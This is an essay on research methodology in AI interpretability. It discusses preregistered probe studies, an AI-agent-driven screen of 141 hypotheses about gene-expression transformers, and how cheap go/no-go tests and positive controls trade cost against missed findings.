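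In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) registered a single final test. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, reads a description of a small maze and chooses route A or B. Sion tested whether the model's activations just before the answer contain the second stop on the route it does not take. The mazes came in pairs that differed only in the unchosen route, and a probe scored a point only if it predicted the right stop in both. Guessing among the six candidates would get both right about 2.8 percent of the time.

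Sion chose the probe on one set of mazes, froze it, and tested it once on the other set. To pass, the probe had to beat four baselines. On the 293 valid pairs, it scored 2.0 percent and beat only the baseline that scored zero, so the verdict was "not met". A simple method that used features of the text and the model's choice scored 19.5 percent. The results on the development data had been similarly poor, at 3.0 percent against 15.6, but Sion still ran the final test without changing the criterion. Recording the activations cost about 75 cents in cloud computing, and the scoring took 30 seconds.

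Although the probe was registered, follow-up checks showed that it could not even identify labels printed in the prompt, so its failure is very weak evidence about the unchosen route. Sion then redesigned the mazes and the probe. The first new result was at chance, but the probe also failed a positive control, so Sion classed the result as inconclusive. Another attempt required a larger dataset, a layer chosen from the positive control alone, and three criteria for an adequate probe. This time the probe met all three criteria and identified the unchosen route 52.1 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent (p = 0.18). A final test would have had only about a 35 percent chance of detecting an effect that small, so Sion closed the investigation. The hypothesis is still open in the sense used here, but testing it again would require a different design.

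In the third study, the registered hypotheses did worse than the observations that replaced them. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked language models trivia questions and then had a simulated user push back. The first hypothesis was that, after misleading pushback, a probe trained on the first answers would predict correctness better than the model's stated confidence. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero, and it met neither of the two thresholds set for it. The second hypothesis was that stated confidence would rise under pushback while the probe's estimate would not, but stated confidence fell by 0.17. Tran had decided beforehand to continue with no surviving hypothesis if this happened.

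Most of the paper is therefore exploratory, and Tran labels it that way. Tran mainly observed that models correct a wrong answer when the user names the right one, but hardly ever when the user only asks again. Tran then registered two more studies of errors that persist after the user repeats the question once. The claim would fail for a model if any message that did not name an answer corrected at least 15 percent of these errors. No such message reached that threshold under the registered scoring method.

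That rule had only one threshold, so a result could fall below it even though the true rate might still be above it. On the largest model, one type of message repaired 6 of 61 errors, or 9.8 percent, but the interval reached 19.8 percent. A separate pass criterion, such as an interval entirely below 15 percent, would have left this result undecided. Tran later ran about 300 more errors per model, which ruled out a rate of 15 percent for every type of message except that one.

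### A record of 141 hypotheses

Li and Sreedhar needed an elaborate system to track 42 predictions. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) recorded 141 hypotheses and had an AI agent do much of the work. The hypotheses concern scGPT and Geneformer, two transformers trained on measurements of how active each gene is in single cells. Each model represents a gene by an activation. Kendiukhov asked whether the arrangement of these activations reflects biology, for example whether a gene's activation lies in a particular position relative to those of the genes it regulates.

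The agent, built on OpenAI's Codex 5.3, had two roles. An *executor* took a hypothesis, wrote and ran the experiment, and reported the effect size, p-values and a verdict. A *brainstormer* read all the results so far and proposed two to four new hypotheses. The loop completed 52 rounds. The hypotheses fell into nine families. Most of the gains below are increases over a baseline in AUROC for distinguishing regulatory gene pairs from other pairs.

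| Family | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent homology | Do the genes form loops? | Yes against shuffled features, no against rewired neighbourhoods |
| Manifold distances | Do distances along a curved surface work better than straight lines? | Gains of 0.013 to 0.026 |
| Cross-model alignment | Do both models arrange genes alike? | Correlation of 0.80 overall, but 19 methods could not reliably match individual genes |
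| Community structure | Do clusters match regulation? | Slightly, with an AUROC of 0.54 |
| Directed topology | Does the geometry show which gene regulates which? | Gain of 0.015 |
| Intrinsic dimensionality | Does local complexity track regulation? | Not on held-out data |
| Sparse descriptors | Do several measures work better together? | Gain of 0.074 |
| Motif and community | Do clusters reflect whether a gene activates or represses another? | Gain of 0.094 |
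| Other geometry | Do curvature or tree-like structure matter? | Mostly negative, with one partial result in immune tissue |

The executor compared these results with null models of increasing strictness:

1. The *feature shuffle* mixes each activation's values across genes, which destroys the geometry.
2. The *label permutation* reassigns at random which gene pairs count as regulatory.
3. *Rewiring* connects each gene to different neighbours but keeps the number of neighbours the same.
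4. The *coexpression-matched* null swaps labels only between gene pairs that are active together to a similar degree. Such genes tend to lie close together whether or not one regulates the other.
5. The *strict audit* requires a result to beat the highest of the 95th percentiles from all the null families at once.

The loop results depend heavily on which control is used. In lung tissue, 11 of scGPT's 12 layers had significantly more loops than the shuffled features, and in the other two datasets all 12 did. But none of 24 tests was significant against the rewired neighbourhoods. One of the distance measures lost about half of its gain of 0.017 under the coexpression-matched null and was no longer significant in two of the three datasets.

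About 70 of the 141 hypotheses were clearly negative and 30 were inconclusive. About 40 were at least positive in direction, roughly 27 of these survived their main null, and fewer than 15 survived the strict audit. Even the survivors had uneven results, with average margins in the final audit of +0.012 in immune tissue, −0.008 in lung tissue and −0.023 in a second lung dataset.

At least 15 hypotheses had raw gains above 0.03 that disappeared under strict controls. A measure called bridge curvature raised AUROC by an average of 0.079, with a gain in all 24 rows of results. These rows shared genes and data, so they were far from independent, and the null versions of the measure produced gains too. The rows belonged to six groups, one for each combination of dataset and type of train–test split, and the real gain did not exceed the null's 95th percentile in any of them. Another measure gained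 0.112 and was positive in all six groups, but it passed this test in only one. Both would have looked like major findings if their gains had been compared only with zero.

The screen also includes a series of hypotheses whose raw gains grew as the evidence for them weakened. The most robust result combined the geometry with a database of which genes activate or repress others. It gained 0.094 and beat its nulls in every group. As later hypotheses added more biological databases, the raw gain rose to 0.134, but the share of groups that passed fell to less than half, then to two of nine, then to none. A record of raw gains alone would have made each step look like progress. Kendiukhov attributes the decline to the null models also having access to some of the added information.

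### What the screen's survivors are worth

The record is unusually complete, since few interpretability papers publish 70 failures. But it isn't a pre-registration, because the brainstormer saw every earlier result before proposing the next hypothesis. From the seventieth hypothesis on, nearly all of them tried to improve on one measure that had done well. The nulls also changed along the way, and the strict audit was the last of the 141. After 52 rounds on the same few datasets, a surviving hypothesis may partly reflect quirks of those datasets. Kendiukhov kept the second lung dataset out of parameter tuning, but that doesn't help much if the brainstormer could read results from it.

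Chance alone probably does not explain the surviving hypotheses. If all 141 were false and each had a 5 percent chance of passing, about seven would pass. If the tests were also independent, 14 or more would pass only about 1 percent of the time, and 27 or more almost never.

Seven is a rough estimate of the false passes expected by chance, and it could be too high or too low. If the tests are correlated, the average is still seven, but the passes would come in clusters, so a much larger number would be less surprising. The brainstormer tends to build on earlier successes, which raises the chance of a false pass above 5 percent. But many hypotheses had to succeed in several groups, and the strict audit is harder to pass than any single null, so the chance should be lower in those cases. About 30 of the 141 hypotheses were variations in method rather than separate claims about biology, and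 5 percent of the other 111 is between five and six.

Beating the null models also does not show that the models learned biology. None of the five nulls uses an untrained network, so some of the structure could come from the input data, as with the probes on a randomised BERT. The most robust result has a further weakness, because the database supplies part of the information used for the prediction, and Kendiukhov acknowledges that the model provides that information only indirectly.

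Bugs in the agent's code are another source of error. The agent wrote each experiment and gave the verdict, so a bug could be recorded as a finding or a failure. Li and Sreedhar guarded against this in their intervention experiments by writing a second scoring program from the text of the registration, without reference to the first. They required the two programs to agree on made-up data before they looked at any real results.

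The screen would be a good source for a registered family. Kendiukhov has published the scripts, so someone could freeze the surviving hypotheses, run each once on a new tissue and on an untrained scGPT, and apply Holm's correction. With 14 members in the family, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0036 for any hypothesis to pass. This test would be the single promotion that İşcan's rule allows.

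### Who checks the date

A registration is only as credible as the evidence that it was written before the results. Moon describes the record in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* as "self-attested, not a public preregistration". An outside timestamp shows that the plan existed before the answers were graded, but some of the model outputs had already been generated. Li and Sreedhar published their plan with its version history, which helps readers follow their reasoning but doesn't prove when the plan was written, because authors can change such a history and set its dates before publishing it.

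A public registry such as the Open Science Framework stores the plan with a date that its authors can't change, which prevents backdating. But the authors could still have run the experiment before registering it, and this is a larger problem in interpretability than in medicine. A drug trial takes years, and its data don't exist when the researchers register it. The weights of an open language model are available to everyone, and an experiment on them may take an hour, so a researcher could run ten versions and register the best one on the same day.

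The safest remedy is to use data that nobody could have examined, such as text published after the registration or a model that isn't finished yet. Another person can also hold the test data. Sion kept the final set of mazes sealed and logged each access, but says the seal would not stop an administrator. Even a self-attested record has some value, because researchers tend to misremember surprising results as expected, and readers can use the record to check whether the paper omits any hypotheses.

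The best evidence that registration changes what gets published comes from psychology. In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

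The whole difference should not be attributed to selective reporting, because researchers chose which format to use, and many of the registered reports were attempts to replicate earlier findings, perhaps ones that people already doubted. Even so, a success rate of 96 percent would require almost every hypothesis to be true and almost every study to have very high power, which is hard to believe. Unlike a private record, a registered report also comes with the journal's promise to publish a failure. Interpretability researchers usually have no such promise. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that negative results and failed replications often end up in chat servers and social media threads. They propose a shared platform where researchers can post and review them.

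The most serious objection is that nobody can specify exploratory work in advance. A researcher studying an unfamiliar model doesn't know what she will find, and a strict plan could stop her from following up the interesting parts. Lan and colleagues, who want more auditing, agree that exploration should be the norm while the field is still working out good practice. They also warn that a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Tran's study partly supports the objection, because its main finding came from an observation that neither registered hypothesis had predicted.

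The objection applies only to registering exploration, which nobody has to do. A researcher can explore whatever she likes for as long as she likes, and register when she wants to claim that something is true of text or models she has not seen. Tran did this with the errors that persist when a question is repeated. McCann even credits the numerical thresholds with leading to a discovery. Separately trained models missed them so clearly that he looked for a reason, and found that their activations differed by a rotation.

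By the time the plan for Sion's probe was final, 16 frozen predictors depended on a way of representing labels that did not work. Before finalizing a plan, it is therefore worth running a pilot with at least one positive control, on data that will not count toward the results. The plan should also be as short as possible. Three claims, each with a null and a threshold, fit on one page, whereas a plan with dozens of predictions takes weeks to prepare and leaves more to amend.

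It is still uncertain how well these practices work in interpretability. The registered studies and the 141-hypothesis screen are all from 2026, several have a single author, and independent groups have not yet replicated them. Some test language models without looking inside them. The studies show that researchers can keep such records with few resources and will publish the failures in them. Only replications can show whether the claims that pass hold up better than unregistered ones.

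## When a cheap test should stop a project, and when it stops a good one

A researcher who has fixed her criteria in advance can also use a cheap test to decide whether to run an expensive study. This is called a *go/no-go test*. It can save most of a research budget, but it can also end a good project without anyone noticing the mistake.

### What a test saves and what it loses

Suppose a group has 20 hypotheses about a model, and two of them are true. A full study of one hypothesis takes 50 units of effort and always determines whether it is true, while a go/no-go test takes 1 unit. The table compares the average results of running a full study of every hypothesis with those of studying only the hypotheses that pass the test.

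| Policy | True hypotheses that pass | False hypotheses that pass | Total cost | Findings | Cost per finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | all | all | 1,000 | 2 | 500 |
| Good test | 80% | 5% | 145 | 1.6 | 91 |
| Test with a weak null | 80% | 60% | 640 | 1.6 | 400 |
| Test with low power | 20% | 5% | 85 | 0.4 | 213 |

With the good test, testing takes 20 units. On average, 1.6 true and 0.9 false hypotheses pass, and those 2.5 full studies take another 125 units. With a weak null, 10.8 false hypotheses pass, and studying them takes 540 units. The low-power test uses the fewest units of any policy in the table, but compared with the good test it saves only 60 units and loses 1.2 findings.

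Which fault is worse depends on how many hypotheses the group could test. If it has only these 20, the weak null wastes money but keeps four times as many findings as the low-power test. A group with one idea that it has spent a year developing is in this position. If the group has an endless supply of similar hypotheses and 1,000 units to spend, the low-power test yields about 4.7 findings, compared with 2.5 for the weak null and 11 for the good test. A group picking through thousands of SAE features is in roughly this position.

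To generalise, let π be the share of hypotheses that are true, C the cost of a full study and c the cost of the test. Let s be the share of true hypotheses that pass, which is the test's power, and f the share of false ones. Then

cost per finding = C + (c + (1 − π) f C) / (π s).

If a finding is worth V units, testing first beats running every study when

(1 − π)(1 − f) C > c + π (1 − s)(V − C).

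The left side is the money saved by stopping false hypotheses. The right side is the price of the test plus the net value of the true hypotheses it stops. In the example, the low-power test is better than running everything only if a finding is worth less than about 570 units. For the good test, the limit is about 2,140. The price of the test hardly matters here, so a group can often afford a better one.

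A false pass is also easier to notice than a false stop, because the full study exposes it. Nobody studies a hypothesis that the test has stopped, so a group can go on losing good projects for years without noticing. The full study is sometimes wrong too. A pass should count only as permission to run it. In the acceptance-guards study, for instance, more than half of the tested features that had passed got no support from the removal test.

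### Which test to run first

When several parts of a project must all succeed, people tend to start with the easy ones. Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, argues for starting with whatever gives the most information per unit of time.

In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90 percent chance of success, while a hard task takes four hours and has a 40 percent chance. Starting with the easy task saves an average of 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes, because the researcher can skip the hard task if the easy one fails. Starting with the hard task saves only 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes, so the easy one should go first. But this assumes that she learns of a failure only at the end of a task. If problems can turn up at any moment, she should compare failure rates, ln(1/p)/T, where p is the chance of success and T the time. The rate is 0.21 per hour for the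 easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, so the hard task should go first, by a narrow margin.

Tests that give a verdict only at the end can be ranked by the chance that the result stops the project, divided by the effort the test takes. If the tests are independent, running them from the highest ratio to the lowest is the best order for any number of tests. This avoids comparing every possible order, which Steinhardt considers unmanageable for more than a few steps because the number of orders grows so fast. Sorting works because swapping two neighbouring tests changes only the expected effort spent on those two, so any unsorted order can be improved by swapping neighbours that are out of order.

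Suppose the researcher claims that her model relies on one feature specifically for French. She guesses the following numbers.

| Test | Hours | Chance that it stops the project | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare French with Spanish text | 1 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Repeat the measurement on new text | 0.5 | 10% | 0.20 |
| Remove the feature and matched controls | 4 | 50% | 0.13 |
| Train an SAE on a randomised model | 8 | 30% | 0.04 |

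In this order she spends 5.6 hours on average before she stops or passes every test, compared with 11.3 in the reverse order. The guesses don't have to be accurate, since even large errors would still leave the eight-hour test last. A full set of frozen SAE baselines, which takes more than a hundred hours of computing, would come even later.

A test's value depends on how likely it is to change her decision, not on how likely its result is to surprise her. If she would be just as willing to study a feature for Romance languages, testing Spanish text can't give her a reason to stop the project, so she can leave it for the full study.

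In *My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) similarly suggests that interpretability researchers ask how they could find out as fast as possible that a direction is doomed, and that they try things on the smallest model first. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, from the same series, he separates exploration from hypothesis testing. He thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they expect a clear hypothesis while they are still exploring. A go/no-go test needs a hypothesis precise enough to fail, so researchers can't use one at that stage, but they can set a deadline. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommended limiting exploration to a fixed period and then validating the findings on a task with measurable results, trying the simplest methods first.

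This advice comes from experience, and nobody has tested it in an experiment. Steinhardt reports making little progress for over a year before adopting his approach, then finishing a project every four months on average, but he had also changed other things.

### A research programme with kill-gates

*Where Cognition Lives* (Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in which go/no-go tests cancelled real experiments. It calls such a test a *kill-gate*, a cheap preregistered measurement "empowered to cancel an expensive experiment". The programme studied small transformers, with 4 to 6 million parameters, that work out the result of a series of reorderings of five items. Each network runs one block up to 24 times and learns when to stop.

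One planned experiment was meant to test whether a network could gain by anticipating hard questions. The questions came in sessions with a shared budget of computing steps, and their difficulty changed at hidden moments. A network that predicted a hard stretch could save steps for it. Before training anything, the team calculated how much a forecaster would gain if it made perfect statistical use of the whole history. The gain was at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 31 combinations of stakes, budgets, session lengths and patterns of change, so the team cancelled the training run.

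This is about the strongest reason to stop a project, because it doesn't depend on how well anyone would have carried it out. If a perfect forecaster gains almost nothing, so will any network. Steinhardt recommends the same method, called *ceilings*. The researcher cheats by substituting an ideal version of the part that is hard to build, and checks whether the project would succeed even then. But the limit of 0.001 applies only to the kinds of session the team scanned.

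For another kill-gate, the team asked whether a control module could usefully add up evidence over the network's steps. The module is a small set of variables that evolves alongside the network and adjusts how long it computes. Adding up evidence could be useful only if the earlier steps contained information about whether the answer will be right that the last step lacked. The team measured this added information with a probe and set the pass threshold at a gain of 0.03 in AUROC.

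The first version of the probe detected nothing. The team then planted an artificial signal in the data and found that the probe was overfitting, which biased it toward a null result. A probe that reads every step has many more inputs than one that reads only the last, so it fits more noise, and the accuracy it loses on new questions can hide a real gain. After recalibration, the probe detected planted signals of about the threshold size. It then measured a gain of 0.0007 on twelve trained networks (95 percent interval −0.0065 to 0.0079).

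The planted-signal test did not change the negative result. But the first null result could have come from the probe, while the second fairly convincingly rules out a gain of 0.03. The reason for the null result is less certain. *Where Cognition Lives* states as fact that the network's state already sums up its own history, whereas a companion paper, *Can a Dynamic Internal Field Govern a Transformer's Cognition?* (2026), calls this explanation proposed and not demonstrated.

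All of this is one group's account of its own practice. The team had set the threshold for the module in a dated document, which it says was not a formal preregistration, and it adjusted the probe after seeing a null result. It did not run the cancelled experiment and had no similar programme without kill-gates for comparison. The account shows that the method is workable, but we can't tell from it how many good projects the gates stopped.

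### Too little data

The most common cause of a false stop is probably a small sample. In the registered family of three claims, the researcher wanted to know whether removing her feature raises the prediction error on French by at least 0.02, and her measurement had a standard error of 0.016. If the true effect is exactly 0.02, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level detects it only 35 percent of the time.

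She could make the test more lenient. At the 20 percent level, its power rises to 66 percent, but it also passes four times as many false hypotheses. Or she could use four times as much text, which halves the standard error and raises the power to 80 percent at the original level. If the test then costs 4 units instead of 1, the results for the 20 hypotheses are as follows:

- The original test costs 100 units in total for 0.7 findings.
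- The lenient test costs 266 units for 1.3 findings.
- The test with more text costs 205 units for 1.6 findings.

The dearer test is the best buy here. A lenient threshold makes more sense when more data is impossible to get.

The formula for power holds only if the test works as intended, so it is better to measure power with a positive control. The researcher takes features unrelated to French, plants an effect of 0.02 in each, runs the whole test on them, and counts how often the result is "go". If 40 of 50 planted effects produce a "go", the estimated power is 80 percent, give or take about 11 points. She should plant the effect in the model's activations if she can, because an effect added to the final scores would not reveal a bug in an earlier step.

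The size of the planted effect matters. If she plants an effect of 0.2 and the test finds it, she has learned only that the test can detect effects ten times as large as the one she cares about. Arrabal-Campos and colleagues therefore report a null result only if their test can detect a planted effect of the threshold size, and they say this rule was more useful than any other practice in their programme. If the test misses the planted effect, the hypothesis is still open and the test needs fixing.

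The same team also shows that a hurried correction can fail in the other direction. It asked a language model with 14 billion parameters each question many times and took the most common answer. It then estimated how much the score could rise if important questions got more of the attempts, having set 0.04 as the smallest gain worth pursuing. The first estimate was far too low, partly because the software drew answers from the stored pool with replacement. Sixteen such draws from a pool of 16 include only about ten of the stored answers on average, which makes voting look less useful than it is. A quick corrected run on 96 questions gave a gain of 0.050, above the threshold, but the full measurement gave 0.024, with an interval from 0.015 to 0.033. If the full measurement used all 768 stored questions, the interval for 96 questions would have extended about 0.025 on either side, too wide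 to distinguish 0.050 from 0.04.

### A null that removes the real signal

A control can also be too strict. Suppose the researcher suspects that her feature responds only to common words such as "les" and "dans", so she compares French passages with control passages that contain these words equally often. The control passages will then be French too, so her feature will score the same on both sets, and she may conclude that it doesn't detect French.

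The mistake of controlling away part of the effect being tested is harder to see in an unfamiliar subject. In Kendiukhov's gene screen, the coexpression-matched null removes a real confound. But two genes may be active together because one regulates the other, so the null may also remove part of the effect the screen was meant to detect.

Arrabal-Campos and colleagues ran into a related problem with a control that fixed the number of steps a network could take. Networks that stopped freely led networks that took the same number of steps on every question by 0.430. The team then forced each network to take the number of steps it had chosen for each question, rounded to a whole number. This should have preserved nearly all of the lead, but only 0.047 remained. The team first concluded that stopping freely was valuable in itself.

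A later audit found another reason for the lead. When a network stopped freely, its answer came from a weighted average of its states over all the steps. When the team forced the number of steps, the answer came from a single state, and the output layer had never been trained on single states. This difference accounted for 0.383 of the lead, and the forcing itself for 0.000. Anyone who had trusted the control would have abandoned fixed step counts because of a mismatch in how the team read out the answers.

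One remedy is to run the control procedure with the supposed cause left in place, as the team did when it forced each network to follow its own choice. If the result still changes, the procedure is destroying something else. Another is to plant a known effect and run both the real analysis and the null control on it. The effect should appear in the real analysis and disappear in the control. If the researcher adds a fixed pattern to every French passage, she will also find it in her word-matched control passages, which shows her that they are French too.

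### Effects that appear only at scale

Trying an idea on a small model is a good way to find bugs, but it can be a poor way to refute a hypothesis. Arrabal-Campos and colleagues predicted that knowing which questions matter most would be especially valuable in tasks where a partial effort earns nothing. In their test task, the model gets a shuffled list of pairs that link letters into a loop and must count the links from one letter to another. The small networks never did better than guessing, even after three rounds of adjustments that the team had declared in advance.

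A pretrained 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, could do the task, and every correct answer contained a complete chain of links. Dividing this model's computing budget by importance as well as difficulty raised the score by 0.131 compared with difficulty alone, more than three times the threshold. In an arithmetic task where partial effort counts for more, the gain was 0.019. The team would have missed this result if it had taken the three failures as a refutation. Size may not be the only reason for the difference, because the large model had also been trained on a vast amount of text and did its reasoning in words.

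Researchers can avoid this by first checking whether the small model can do the task. If it can't, the hypothesis stays open. If it can, and the effect is missing, they can repeat the test on two or three larger models to see whether the effect grows. Finding no effect across a tenfold range of sizes is a much better reason to stop than finding none in one model. Results from the smallest model can also be too encouraging. Heap and colleagues found that random networks matched the trained one more closely at the largest model size, so testing only the smallest would have overstated the difference.

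Steinhardt argues that a researcher who says "I tried X and it didn't work" has usually tried one of perhaps a thousand ways of doing X. Before giving up on an approach, Steinhardt wants an argument that the whole approach won't work, and he treats pessimism as a reason to look for one.

### Should scientists choose experiments at random?

In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman challenge the idea that theories should guide the choice of experiments. They simulated groups of five or ten scientists learning about an artificial world of objects. Each object has 20 or 100 measurable properties, and the objects form 2, 10 or 30 clusters. In each experiment, a scientist fixes one property at a chosen value, receives an object with roughly that value, and records all or half of its properties. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network that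 compresses each object to three or six numbers and uses them to approximately reconstruct it.

The scientists differ in how they choose the next experiment. Some try to falsify their theory by sampling near a past observation it explains badly, while others try to confirm it by sampling near one it explains well. Others look for cases where two theories disagree, or for observations as unlike the earlier ones as possible, and some choose at random. The table shows each strategy's average error relative to random choice, over about 9,060 simulations. A positive number means the strategy led to a worse theory than random choice did.

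| Strategy | Error on the group's own data | Error on the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |

The scientists who chose experiments by following their theories explained their own data better than those who chose at random, but they explained the wider world less well. They couldn't notice the problem because they kept collecting similar observations, which were easier to explain. Starting them with better theories, trained on up to 100 random observations each, did not change the ranking.

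The simulated scientists don't run go/no-go tests. They never drop a theory, and "falsification" only means collecting more data near an anomaly. Every experiment takes the same resources, so no small test could spare them a large study. Their scores also depend on the whole simulated world, which favours broad samples and gives no credit for specialising. Dubova and colleagues acknowledge this last limit and note that theory-driven experiments may be faster or easier to carry out. They don't advise individual scientists to avoid such experiments in every case, but they question the priority that funders and journals give them.

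For funding decisions, the main difference between the simulation and the 20 hypotheses is what a wasted experiment costs. In the simulation, almost any observation teaches the scientist something about the world. Among the 20 hypotheses, 18 full studies would each cost 50 units and show only that one claim is false. Choosing full studies at random would cost 500 units per finding, compared with 91 for the good test, and the simulation gives no reason to accept the higher cost.

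A researcher who tests her French feature only on passages like the ones where she found it is collecting data much as scientists do when they look for confirmation. A random sample from a broad collection of text would protect her against this. The list of hypotheses should be broad too. If a group proposes only variations on its last success, many of them may pass, but the group will learn little about the rest of the model. *Exploit or Explore?*, an empirical study of how scientific labs allocate resources, estimates that the labs' output and citations would have fallen substantially if they had not explored. This is some evidence for testing a wider range of hypotheses, but citations don't measure whether the findings were true, and exploring is not the same as choosing at random.

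As a compromise, a funder could use a go/no-go test to decide most projects but fund full studies of a few randomly chosen ones that failed it. In the example, one such study per batch raises the cost from 145 units to 195 and adds only about 0.02 findings, so it is a poor way to make discoveries. These studies are useful for checking the test, because the share of rejected hypotheses that are true depends on the test's power. That share is about one in 44 at 80 percent power and about one in 12 at 20 percent. A positive control measures power far more cheaply, but only for the kinds of effect that someone thought to plant.
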